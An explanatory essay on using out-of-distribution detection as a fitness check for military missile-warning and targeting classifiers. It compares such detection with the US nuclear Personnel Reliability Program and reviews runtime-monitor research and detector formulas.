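# Out-of-distribution detection as a fitness check for military warning and targeting classifiers

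## Fitness checks for people, and classifiers that meet unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that studies how to detect when a program receives an input unlike its training data. The program is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different statistical population than those examples. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier, scores every input for unfamiliarity, and raises a novelty flag when the score crosses a threshold.

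A classifier's mistake on an unfamiliar input could be grave in at least two military uses. A warning classifier helps decide whether sensor data show a missile launch or an attack. A targeting classifier identifies objects in sensor data as possible military targets. In the United States, people who handle nuclear weapons are already subject to ongoing fitness checks, and commanders take them off duty when there is reason to doubt their fitness. An OOD detector might provide a comparable check on a classifier. The strength of the comparison depends partly on what the human programme involves in practice, and that programme is less like a daily test than "fitness check" suggests.

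### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) allows only people who have shown themselves reliable to do specified work with nuclear weapons, the systems that command and control them, or the fissile material inside them. The manual's latest changes date from May 2022, and GlobalSpec's standards catalogue lists that version as current in its entry *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2022). The Air Force and the Space Force use a longer text, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which reprints the manual and adds rules for those two services.

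A certifying official, normally the commander or director of the unit, decides who is admitted after weighing a background investigation, personnel and health records, and a personal interview. Candidates must be dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient, and flexible when the working environment changes, including in emergencies. This last requirement has no easy counterpart in software, because an official can reasonably expect a competent adult to cope with some situations that training didn't cover, but nobody can assume the same of a learned classifier.

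After certification, people undergo continuing evaluation, which the Department of Defense defines as an ongoing process covering duty performance, reliability, and behaviour on and off duty. The certifying official must observe them "on a frequent and consistent basis", and supervisors, medical staff and security offices pass on what they learn. Everyone in the programme must also report anything about themselves or others in it that may affect reliability, and failing to do so gives the official another reason to doubt them. For example, a missile officer who sees a doctor must first tell the clinic that he or she is in the programme. If the doctor prescribes a sedating drug that could impair judgement, the medical authority notifies the certifying official at once. Under the Department of the Air Force's rules, that notice must arrive before the officer next performs nuclear duties.

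The daily part of the programme is observation and reporting during ordinary work. The procedures for continuing evaluation do not require crew members to pass a test before each shift. Certified military members of the Air Force and Space Force take a drug test once every calendar year, repeat their training at least every 15 months, and submit a new security questionnaire every five years. People in designated command and control posts may also be given random polygraph examinations.

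The Department of the Air Force requires a records screening and an interview with the certifying official before a certified person can return to active status after more than 60 days on deployment, temporary duty or leave in a place where continuing evaluation is impossible. The screening must cover the whole gap, and the requirement applies even if nobody suspects a problem. This is probably the closest human parallel to a novelty flag, which indicates that a classifier is operating outside the conditions in which people have checked its performance, but does not show that it has made a mistake.

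Suspension is one of two ways to remove a person from nuclear duties, and it does not start any process to revoke the certification. Many people may recommend it, but only the certifying official may order it. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year. The person can return to duty at any point if the cause no longer applies. Suspension is mandatory in some cases, such as suspected suicidal behaviour, when it lasts until a mental health assessment is complete.

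Decertification is slower and much harder to undo. The certifying official concludes that the person no longer meets the standard and gives written reasons within 15 working days. A higher-level reviewing official must then approve the decision, which goes on the person's permanent record. Reinstatement requires consent from the military department or equivalent body, followed by a new initial screening. In the Air Force and Space Force, if the cause of a suspension persists, the person must be decertified within the year. The Department of the Air Force says that losing certification is neither a punishment nor grounds for one.

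A novelty flag on one input looks much more like a reason for suspension than for decertification, because it raises a doubt quickly and a later review may well dispel that doubt.

The programme manuals' table of typical positions names missile crews, bomber crews, weapons technicians, guards and people who handle launch codes, but not the operators of missile-warning sensors. Some warning personnel may fall under one entry, which covers staff who could harm the few nodes on which nuclear command and control almost wholly depends. The comparison with a warning classifier therefore uses a standard meant for people who handle the weapons and the orders, and that standard does not clearly cover the people who work beside the classifier.

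### How a classifier reaches an answer

Much of the human programme relies on self-report. A classifier's closest equivalent is the confidence figure attached to its answer. The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows why that figure is a poor substitute.

Take a warning classifier with three classes: missile launch, aircraft, and solar glare. Its input might be a short sequence of infrared images. The program represents the images as numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable weights the developers settled during training. Out come three raw scores, one per class: z₁, z₂ and z₃. A common last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one. The share for the first class is

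p₁ = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

and the other two follow the same pattern. With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "missile launch" receives about 94% and each of the others less than 5%. An operator would see a launch report with 94% confidence.

Training gives these shares their meaning. Developers run the program on thousands or millions of examples whose class they know, and after each batch they adjust the weights so that the correct class would get a larger share. They then test the program on examples they held back. If it is right about 94% of the time when it gives a class a 94% share, the figure is a fair guide for inputs like those in the test, but the test is not evidence that the figure is reliable for other kinds of input.

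The softmax shares must add up to one across the listed classes, so nothing is left over for "something else". Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 give the same 94% as before, although each is three points lower. The final percentage therefore may not show that an unfamiliar input produced weak support for all three classes.

Developers can add a fourth class called "other". This helps only partly, because they have to fill that class with examples too. The program learns what those particular examples look like, but the training data still leaves out many other kinds of input.

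Many systems also withhold an answer when the most likely class has a low probability. This catches inputs for which the known classes have similar probabilities. It does not reliably catch inputs that belong to none of those classes, because they can still fall far to one side of a decision boundary and get a high probability for one class.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same statistical population as the training data. That population is defined by the types of object, the sensor, viewing angle, weather, season, and background, and by how often each combination occurs. The training data may include thousands of pictures of a tank but none of that tank in snow.

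An input can be OOD in two main ways. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training. The table gives an invented example of each. The warning classifier has the three classes used above, and the targeting classifier has the classes tank, truck and missile launcher.

| | Missile warning | Targeting |
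|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | A familiar missile type takes off in clear weather, in view of a satellite whose data the developers used | A familiar tank stands in a summer field, in an image from the usual height and angle |
| OOD: covariate shift | The same missile type takes off under thick cloud, in view of a new satellite at a low angle | The same tank stands half under snow, in an image from almost straight above |
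| OOD: semantic shift | A gas pipeline explodes and burns | A combine harvester crosses the field |

Under covariate shift, the correct label is among the classifier's options, and the classifier may still choose it, as many do despite some snow. Under semantic shift, none of the labels is correct, so the classifier will label the pipeline fire a launch, an aircraft or glare, and the harvester a tank, a truck or a launcher, whatever its confidence score.

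Whether a new kind of input counts as covariate shift or semantic shift depends on how the developers defined the classes. If a classifier only separates launches from everything else, the launch of a missile with an entirely new design is covariate shift, because it is still a launch. The same event is semantic shift for a classifier that sorts launches by missile type, because the new type is not one of its classes. An engineer's promise that a monitor will catch "new threats" could therefore refer to either problem.

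### The American warning chain

Where a learned classifier might fit depends on how the United States gets from a flash of heat to a warning. A fairly detailed public account is in a Strategic Command instruction from September 2011, which the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) summarises it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and cautions that the instruction may have been superseded and that newer systems may have replaced much of the technology. The steps described below follow the 2011 instruction.

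The chain has three stages:

- *Detection* means picking out an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear detonation, against background noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and against the known population of satellites.
- *Discrimination* means processing the data on that event, for example its direction and location, to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not.
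- *Notification* means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or by voice, so that they know who launched what, when and where.

Detection means telling a rocket from a glint of sunlight, while "discrimination" here means only judging where a real missile is going. A learned classifier could serve at either stage, but an unfamiliar input would do different harm at each. During detection, the classifier might report an unusual heat source as a launch, or miss an unusual launch against the background. During discrimination, it might assign the wrong category to a real missile on an unusual path. In its instruction, Strategic Command treats the rate of anomalous reports as something operators can adjust, with some loss of performance, but never reduce to zero.

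Infrared satellites provide the first evidence of a missile launch. The Space-Based Infrared System and older Defense Support Program satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and a control station at Buckley in Colorado combines their data into event reports. Ground radars, which in 2011 included early warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, provide separate evidence. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, planners call confirmation by both "dual phenomenology". For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, validates and assesses the event and warns both governments.

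The same satellites feed a second system, which warns troops in a region of short-range missiles. Hayes explains that commanders in the region want reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones in return, whereas strategic warning is supposed to be unambiguous as well as timely. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, as a guard against accidents. The site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis or war.

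The chain already had fitness checks for its equipment. Staff rated each type of sensor system by the share of the threat area it covered: green for 75% or more, red for less than 25%, and yellow in between. They gave each element of the regional system the lowest rating among its sensors, its processors and its communications, and they had to report at once any change in status expected to last more than two minutes. These are sensible checks of whether the equipment works. But they would not detect that a working satellite had sent a working processor a signal unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so every rating could be green while the classifier's output was unreliable.

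Strategic Command also had a procedure for bad reports. When a fault in the regional system kept producing errors, staff had to stop the release of false data, if necessary by switching off the systems that sent reports out until someone had corrected the problem. This is close to suspension in the PRP sense, but it begins once errors have come to light. An OOD detector is attractive because it might give grounds for doubt earlier.

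### Machine learning in missile warning today

There is little public evidence that learned classifiers are now used in this chain. Hayes writes that artificial intelligence "no doubt" supplements the warning system today, but he gives no example, so the remark is best read as a supposition. The passages he quotes from 2011 describe automatic data processing and human operators who release reports, but no learned classifier. This does not show that the armed forces have kept machine learning out, because much of the instruction remains secret and computing has changed a great deal in the fifteen years since.

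The most relevant industrial example is Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false missile tracks, described in press reports in January 2024. Its present status is unclear. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), published in September 2026, does not mention it among its examples of industry's work in this area. The article instead lists Northrop Grumman's partnership with the firm Camgian, announced in July, to bring artificial intelligence into air and missile defence, and a similar venture between BAE and Scale AI. An omission from a short news article is weak evidence, but there is no good basis for counting the false-track software as a system in service. The two partnerships are announcements, and they concern defence against missiles more than strategic warning of attack.

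The clearest statement of what the Pentagon wants is a September 2026 request for proposals for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". It came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces. According to Military Times, the software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Proposals were due on 24 September, so at that date there was nothing yet to deploy. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition, so the engine may move quickly from plan to service.

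The workload and the limits of existing tools help explain the appeal. Hayes cites six to 20 missile launches in an uneventful shift at Buckley, compared with the hundreds that may be launched in a single day of a war like those in Ukraine or the Middle East. The Defense Innovation Unit complains that existing tools struggle to separate objects that fly close together, follow emerging threats and keep threat models current. The last two complaints are, in effect, that the world changes and the software no longer matches it.

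Under the reported terms, the engine must issue alerts with confidence scores and support both fully automated workflows and those with an analyst in charge. ExecutiveGov reports that it must also give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects, even when the data are degraded. Neither account mentions a requirement to detect inputs outside the training data, though the solicitation itself may contain one, or the unit may ask for it later. If the buyer asks only for high confidence, the classifier may report high confidence even on inputs it should not classify.

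Companies are to demonstrate their tools in an unclassified test environment, which is a practical way to let commercial firms compete. But the demonstration data will presumably differ from the classified feeds the engine would process in service, so the first distribution shift could come as soon as the software is deployed.

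## Deciding what counts as unfit

The Personnel Reliability Program gives a certifying official a written standard for judging a person. Engineers have no single equivalent for a classifier. They use at least three standards, and an input can fail one while passing the others. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines all three in common terms and compares them in one experiment. The experiment uses an object detector that draws a box around the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Although this detector does not choose among classes, the definitions also apply to warning and targeting classifiers.

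### Three standards and their monitors

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the true answer.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work, such as place, weather and time of day. An input x is in the ODD if it complies with the written specification. An ODD monitor checks the conditions against explicit rules, often using readings from other instruments, and can reject an input before the classifier runs.

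Let D_ID be the set of all in-distribution inputs. An OOD monitor rejects an input x when x ∉ D_ID. Dario and colleagues are stricter than most of the field in letting the monitor use only the input and the data that come with it, never the classifier's internal values or output. They argue that if a strange internal value triggers the flag, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the classifier misread an ordinary one.

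The model scope, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, is the set of inputs that one classifier gets right. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor tries to reject all other inputs, using the classifier's internal values or its output. Different classifiers have different scopes, even when trained on the same data. Many published "OOD detectors", including simple confidence thresholds, are OMS monitors under this scheme.

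| Monitor | Rejects an input that | Invented case for a warning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | breaks a stated operating condition | The satellite's viewing angle is below the permitted minimum |
| OOD | does not resemble the training data | The angle is permitted, but no training image shows a launch through volcanic ash |
| OMS | the classifier probably gets wrong | An aircraft crosses a sunlit cloud, as in many training images, but the classifier's internal values are unlike those behind its correct answers |

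The remedy depends on which standard the input fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car built for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples. The car may also fail on a sign that the training images do cover, because the training settings left a gap in the model. More data would help with the rare sign but might not fix the gap.

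Dario and colleagues treat D_ID as a subset of the ODD, since developers are supposed to write the specification first and then collect data to match. But only 7,868 (about 64%) of the 12,212 training images in LARD, the public set of runway pictures they used, met the conditions they had specified. They discarded the rest. If they had trained on all the images, the OOD monitor would have learned to treat some conditions outside the ODD as in-distribution.

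### The runway experiment

The specification required a runway with standard markings, fully visible, in clear daylight, with the aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, with limits on the aircraft's path and on its roll, pitch and yaw. Dario and colleagues tuned YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

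All three monitors were deliberately simple. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone, but could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four fell at the extremes of the training data. For the OMS monitor, the researchers recorded values from the layer before the program's output whenever the program correctly found a runway, and drew boxes around them. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside the boxes.

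The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The researchers counted an image as an error if the program missed the runway or drew a wrong box. By their strict standard, a box was right only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. They scored the monitors on three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share where the monitor rejected a wrong answer, residual hazard is the share where it let a wrong answer through, and availability cost is the share where it rejected a right answer.

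| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Of the images the monitors let through, 17.7% were still misclassified, compared with 20.2% when there was no monitor.

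The OMS monitor was the best at separating wrong answers from right ones. About 38% of the images it rejected had been misclassified, compared with about 22% for the ODD and OOD monitors, which was barely above the error rate in the whole test set. On ordinary images, then, knowing that a picture was unusual barely helped predict whether the classifier had misread it.

The monitors' ranking reversed when the images were damaged. The researchers applied five kinds of corruption (brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur) to the test images at three levels of severity. This didn't change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect, and they tested only the other two. Under the heaviest noise, the program was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor let through 94% of the errors, probably because the noise had also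 disturbed the internal values it relied on.

The OOD monitor also failed in some conditions. Under medium "frosted" blur, the program's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of images, about the same share as for clean images. In medium fog it rejected 79% of images, although the program had classified three-quarters of those correctly. Dario and colleagues say monitors that reject so many correct answers are not ready for safety-critical use.

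### Novelty as a stand-in for error

The idea of model scope comes from an earlier paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022); three of its four authors also worked on the runway study. Its argument starts from the purpose of a monitor, which is to stop wrong answers before they do harm. Researchers test for novelty instead because they assume that a classifier is competent on data like its training data and incompetent elsewhere. Both parts of this assumption can be wrong, because classifiers often generalise to unfamiliar inputs and also make mistakes on familiar ones.

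A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a warning classifier handles 10,000 events, of which 100 are novel. It misclassifies 40 of the novel events and 99 of the 9,900 familiar ones, for a total of 139 errors. A perfect novelty detector added to this classifier would flag all 100 novel events and nothing else.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector rejects (novel) | 40 | 60 |
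| Detector accepts (familiar) | 99 | 9,801 |

The perfect detector catches 40 of the 139 errors, or 29%, and rejects 60 correct answers. The error rate among accepted answers falls only from 1.39% to 1%. Better novelty detection cannot improve these figures, because the detector already separates novel inputs from familiar ones without error.

At least 60 of the 100 novel events must be covariate shift, such as a known missile type under unusual cloud, because the classifier got 60 of them right. If all 100 belonged to classes absent from training, the classifier would get every one wrong, and the detector would catch 100 of 199 errors without rejecting any correct answers.

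Guérin and colleagues also measured the effect on two neural network classifiers. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which covered new classes, covariate shifts and deliberate attacks. The detector did best with new classes, but even there it missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests.

That 7% looks much better than the 71% missed in the invented example, but the result depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. If 5,000 of the 10,000 events belonged to new classes and the classifier erred on 1% of the rest, a perfect novelty detector would catch 5,000 of 5,050 errors. A test set with many novel inputs therefore overstates the share of errors a novelty detector will catch in service, where most inputs are familiar.

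Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes OOD. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any of those steps could be the threshold. It is much clearer whether the classifier's answer is wrong, at least in a laboratory where someone has labelled the pictures.

### What later work has made of the distinction

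Some researchers treat an input as unfit when the classifier gets it wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for monitors, counts a monitor as good if it rejects incorrect predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect OOD inputs were generally worse at detecting failures.

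In one robotics experiment, detecting that a system's inputs had shifted was easier than predicting whether the system would fail. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a robot-control model that failed in 27.5% of runs when the layout of the scene changed and in 77.5% when the camera changed. Every kind of shift produced both successes and failures. The paper measured its detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Training on examples of the shifts helped its detector recognise shifted inputs with an AUROC of 0.945. Predicting which shifted runs would fail was harder, with an AUROC of 0.685 after ten steps of a run and 0.850 after 60. An operator of such a robot would therefore know early that something had changed, but would have to wait for a more reliable prediction of failure.

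Others keep both standards and give each its own threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough. They measured the results with F1, a score out of 100 that rewards accepting right answers and penalises accepting wrong ones. On a standard set of small images, adding a novelty score to the confidence score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 at best when the unfamiliar inputs were far-OOD (plainly different from the training data). When they were near-OOD (close look-alikes), F1 rose from 67.4 to 67.7 at best, possibly because the novelty score missed many of the same inputs as the confidence score.

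*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for something slightly different. In its runway system, an input is out of model scope when the network has not found enough of the features that matter for the task, such as runway edges and markings. This responds to guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, which lists a model's input, output and internal picture of the situation as targets for monitoring. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of 512 internal features, but the test set was artificial, so its performance on naturally occurring failures is still unknown.

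### Why novelty still matters

The case against novelty detection relies on the classifier's error rate on novel events, which operators would not know. In the invented example, the figure of 40 errors in 100 novel events is an assumption. In service, staff could estimate the 1% error rate on familiar events from held-out tests, but they would have no such estimate for events that nobody anticipated. The classifier might get all 100 right, in which case rejecting them would discard 100 correct answers and prevent no errors, or it might get all 100 wrong.

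Engineers cannot easily remove this ignorance. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) train a program to estimate how likely each of a classifier's answers is to be correct. They acknowledge that nobody can ensure these estimates are reliable on new data without specific assumptions about how those data differ from the old. OMS monitors have the same weakness, illustrated by the heavy-noise result, because engineers fit them to the classifier's behaviour on known examples.

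A novelty flag supports the more modest conclusion that the evidence of reliability does not cover this case, a conclusion like the one behind the 60-day rule for absent personnel. This is a good reason to have a novelty detector, but not to rely on one alone, since 99 of the 139 errors in the example are on familiar events. It also does not settle whether the system should withhold every flagged answer, because the 60 correct ones might include a correct report of a launch.

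In practice, many detectors also do not measure novelty very well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. A detector built on the classifier's internal features scored an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance, because the training had not required the classifier to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

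### One input or a whole shift

All the monitors so far assess one input at a time. One could instead assess the classifier itself over a period, such as a shift or a day. Guérin and colleagues mention this possibility in passing, noting that one could call a *set* of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen threshold. That definition is clear, but it does not apply to any single image.

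Pouget and colleagues build their method on a similar idea. They call a classifier suitable for a new batch of data if

accuracy on the new batch ≥ accuracy on the test data − m

where m is the largest drop the user will tolerate. Nobody has the true answers for the new batch, so the method estimates accuracy from the classifier's outputs and applies a statistical test. It returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". The team tried it almost 29,000 times on a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images. In about 8,400 of those trials, accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the new data, and the method never returned "suitable".

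The two kinds of verdict can disagree. Suppose the invented warning classifier, with its error rates of 40% on novel events and 1% on familiar ones, handles 500 events in a shift. Normally about five would be novel, and its expected accuracy would be about 98.6%. If 100 were novel, its expected accuracy would drop to 91.2%, and with m set at three points it would be unfit for that shift. It would still be right about most individual events, including 60% of the flagged ones. A classifier could also pass for the whole shift but be wrong about the one event that mattered.

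Judging whether the input distribution has shifted resembles a personnel fitness check. A certifying official uses evidence gathered over time to judge whether a person should be on duty, and does not approve each decision the person makes. A flag on one input is more like a doctor's or supervisor's report to that official. A single report can be serious enough to justify immediate suspension, but the suspension covers all of the person's nuclear duties.

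The shift verdict is not sufficient for missile warning, despite the closer resemblance. Pouget and colleagues designed their method for covariate shift and average accuracy. They assume that nobody is trying to deceive it, and they say that it does not address safety-critical uses in which each answer has to be right. Rare events also provide little data for the method. Hayes reports six to 20 launches in an uneventful shift at Buckley. Even if staff later established the truth about all 20, a classifier that misreads 5% of launches would make no errors in about 36% of 20-launch shifts. If an alarming event comes ten minutes into the shift, the operator has only the verdict on that input.

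## Choosing a detector and knowing what it measures

A detector judges each input by its unfamiliarity score, which engineers can compute in dozens of ways. Most of these methods are "post-hoc", meaning engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. That suits a warning or targeting classifier that has already passed its acceptance tests, but it limits the score to what the classifier learned by training to tell its own classes apart.

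A post-hoc score can use the classifier's raw scores, one for each class, or its features, which are the numbers it computes in the layer just before the raw scores. One common image network has 2,048 features.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector uses the confidence figure itself. Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the softmax shares:

MSP(x) = max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

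The detector flags an input when this number falls below the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a simple baseline. Li and colleagues still describe it as highly competitive in the 2025 paper that included the test on dogs.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. The calculation uses the same exponentials as softmax but takes the logarithm of their sum:

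LSE(x) = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Energy is the negative of this log-sum-exp. An unfamiliar input should have a low log-sum-exp and therefore high energy. In the earlier example, raw scores of (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) both gave 94% confidence. Their log-sum-exps are 4.07 and 1.07, so an energy detector could separate them.

Three more invented inputs to the warning classifier show where the two methods give different results. The raw scores are listed in the order missile launch, aircraft, solar glare. For the first input, the exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 8,113. Dividing 8,103 by 8,113 gives a share of 0.999, and the natural logarithm of 8,113 is 9.0.

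| Raw scores | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 2, 1) | 0.999 | 9.0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| (9, 8.9, 1) | 0.52 | 9.6 |

Both methods rate the first input as familiar and the second as less familiar, but they differ on the third. Suppose the third input is a fast aircraft with a hot exhaust, a type that is common in the training data and often looks like a launch. The classifier has strong support for two classes and almost none for glare. Maximum softmax probability ranks this input as the least familiar of the three, while log-sum-exp ranks it as the most familiar. With thresholds of 0.6 and 5, a softmax detector would flag only the third input and an energy detector only the second.

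The energy detector correctly treats the third input as familiar, but the classifier's answer on it is close to a coin toss, and an operator would probably want to know that.

Energy depends on the overall level of the raw scores, which standard training does not constrain because it improves only the softmax shares. Trained networks tend to produce higher raw scores on familiar inputs, but training does not guarantee this.

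### Scores from the features

Lee and colleagues proposed a detector in 2018 that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes. Engineers first run the training data through the classifier. For each class c they compute the average feature list, μ_c, and they compute a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a new input with features h, the Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre:

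M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the distance so that a departure counts for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. For example, a class might be centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between them. Inputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a straight-line distance of 2 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis scores are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the first looks ordinary and the second very unusual.

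The method assumes that the features of each class form one roughly elliptical cloud, with the same shape for every class. It also depends on how the classifier arranges its features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) recounts that the method worked well on small image sets but gave unstable results on the much larger ImageNet, until researchers found that rescaling the features beforehand removed much of the instability.

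Nearest-neighbour detection, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops the assumption about shape. Engineers store the features of the training examples, and the score is the distance from the new input to its k-th closest stored example:

N(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored feature list. A large distance means that few training examples lie nearby. The choice of k matters for rare events. If the training data include only 30 launches of some missile type and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new launch of that type must belong to another type or class, and the detector may flag a launch it should accept.

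### Ensembles and models of the data

A deep ensemble replaces one classifier with several. In the form that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, engineers train perhaps five networks from different random starting weights and average their softmax shares. The networks should agree where the training data settled the answer and disagree elsewhere. A standard identity separates the two sources of doubt:

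entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and two classes at 50% each have an entropy of one bit. Suppose two networks both give launch and aircraft 50% each. The average is an even split, the average entropy is one bit, and the disagreement is zero. Now suppose one network gives launch 99% and the other gives it 1%. The average is the same even split, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.92 bits. A single confidence figure would not distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which equally good networks conflict. This method needs several times the computing for each input, and it is not post-hoc because the engineers must train the extra networks.

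Density and generative models work independently of the classifier. Engineers train a separate model to estimate p(x), roughly how probable an input is under the training distribution, and flag inputs with low values. When such a model works on raw inputs, it is an OOD monitor even by the strict definition of Dario and colleagues. However, several groups have reported since 2018 that these models can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. One reason, as Li and colleagues explain, is that some of the models respond mainly to correlations between neighbouring pixels and much less to the picture's content. An infrared frame is mostly smooth background, so a model could rate a frame containing a strange event as probable because the background is ordinary.

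### The case against these scores

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures what users want to know, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual, and output-based scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain among its own labels. Either can track novelty in many cases, but they argue that both also fail in ways that no change to the formula will fix.

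In the test on dogs, the plainest case, the classifier was 95% accurate on its three classes, but the features it computed for dogs almost completely overlapped those for cats, which explains why the Mahalanobis detector performed near chance. A smaller network that sorted cars from trucks had the same range of confidence on pictures of dogs as on pictures of trucks.

Toy classifiers with two or three classes might exaggerate the problem, so the paper also measures it on four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It uses three sets of unfamiliar images: new object classes from a larger version of ImageNet, photographs of plants and animals, and close-ups of textures. For each pairing of network and image set, it trains an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar examples, so the paper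 uses the oracle's AUROC on fresh images as a stand-in for the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. The paper treats the shortfall as error that no such detector can remove, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible oracle might have separated them better.

Much of the remaining error had a different cause. The features often contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but engineers could not have found it without examples of such inputs. When the team kept only the feature directions that best exposed a particular unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, directions chosen to expose one set made detection worse on the others.

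*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a later study of documents and images, tested 19 settings in which a class was truly absent from training and found much the same gap. A reader trained with labelled examples of the missing class picked it out with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those examples closed the gap. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who retracts an earlier headline result in the same paper, but the finding fits the oracle experiment.

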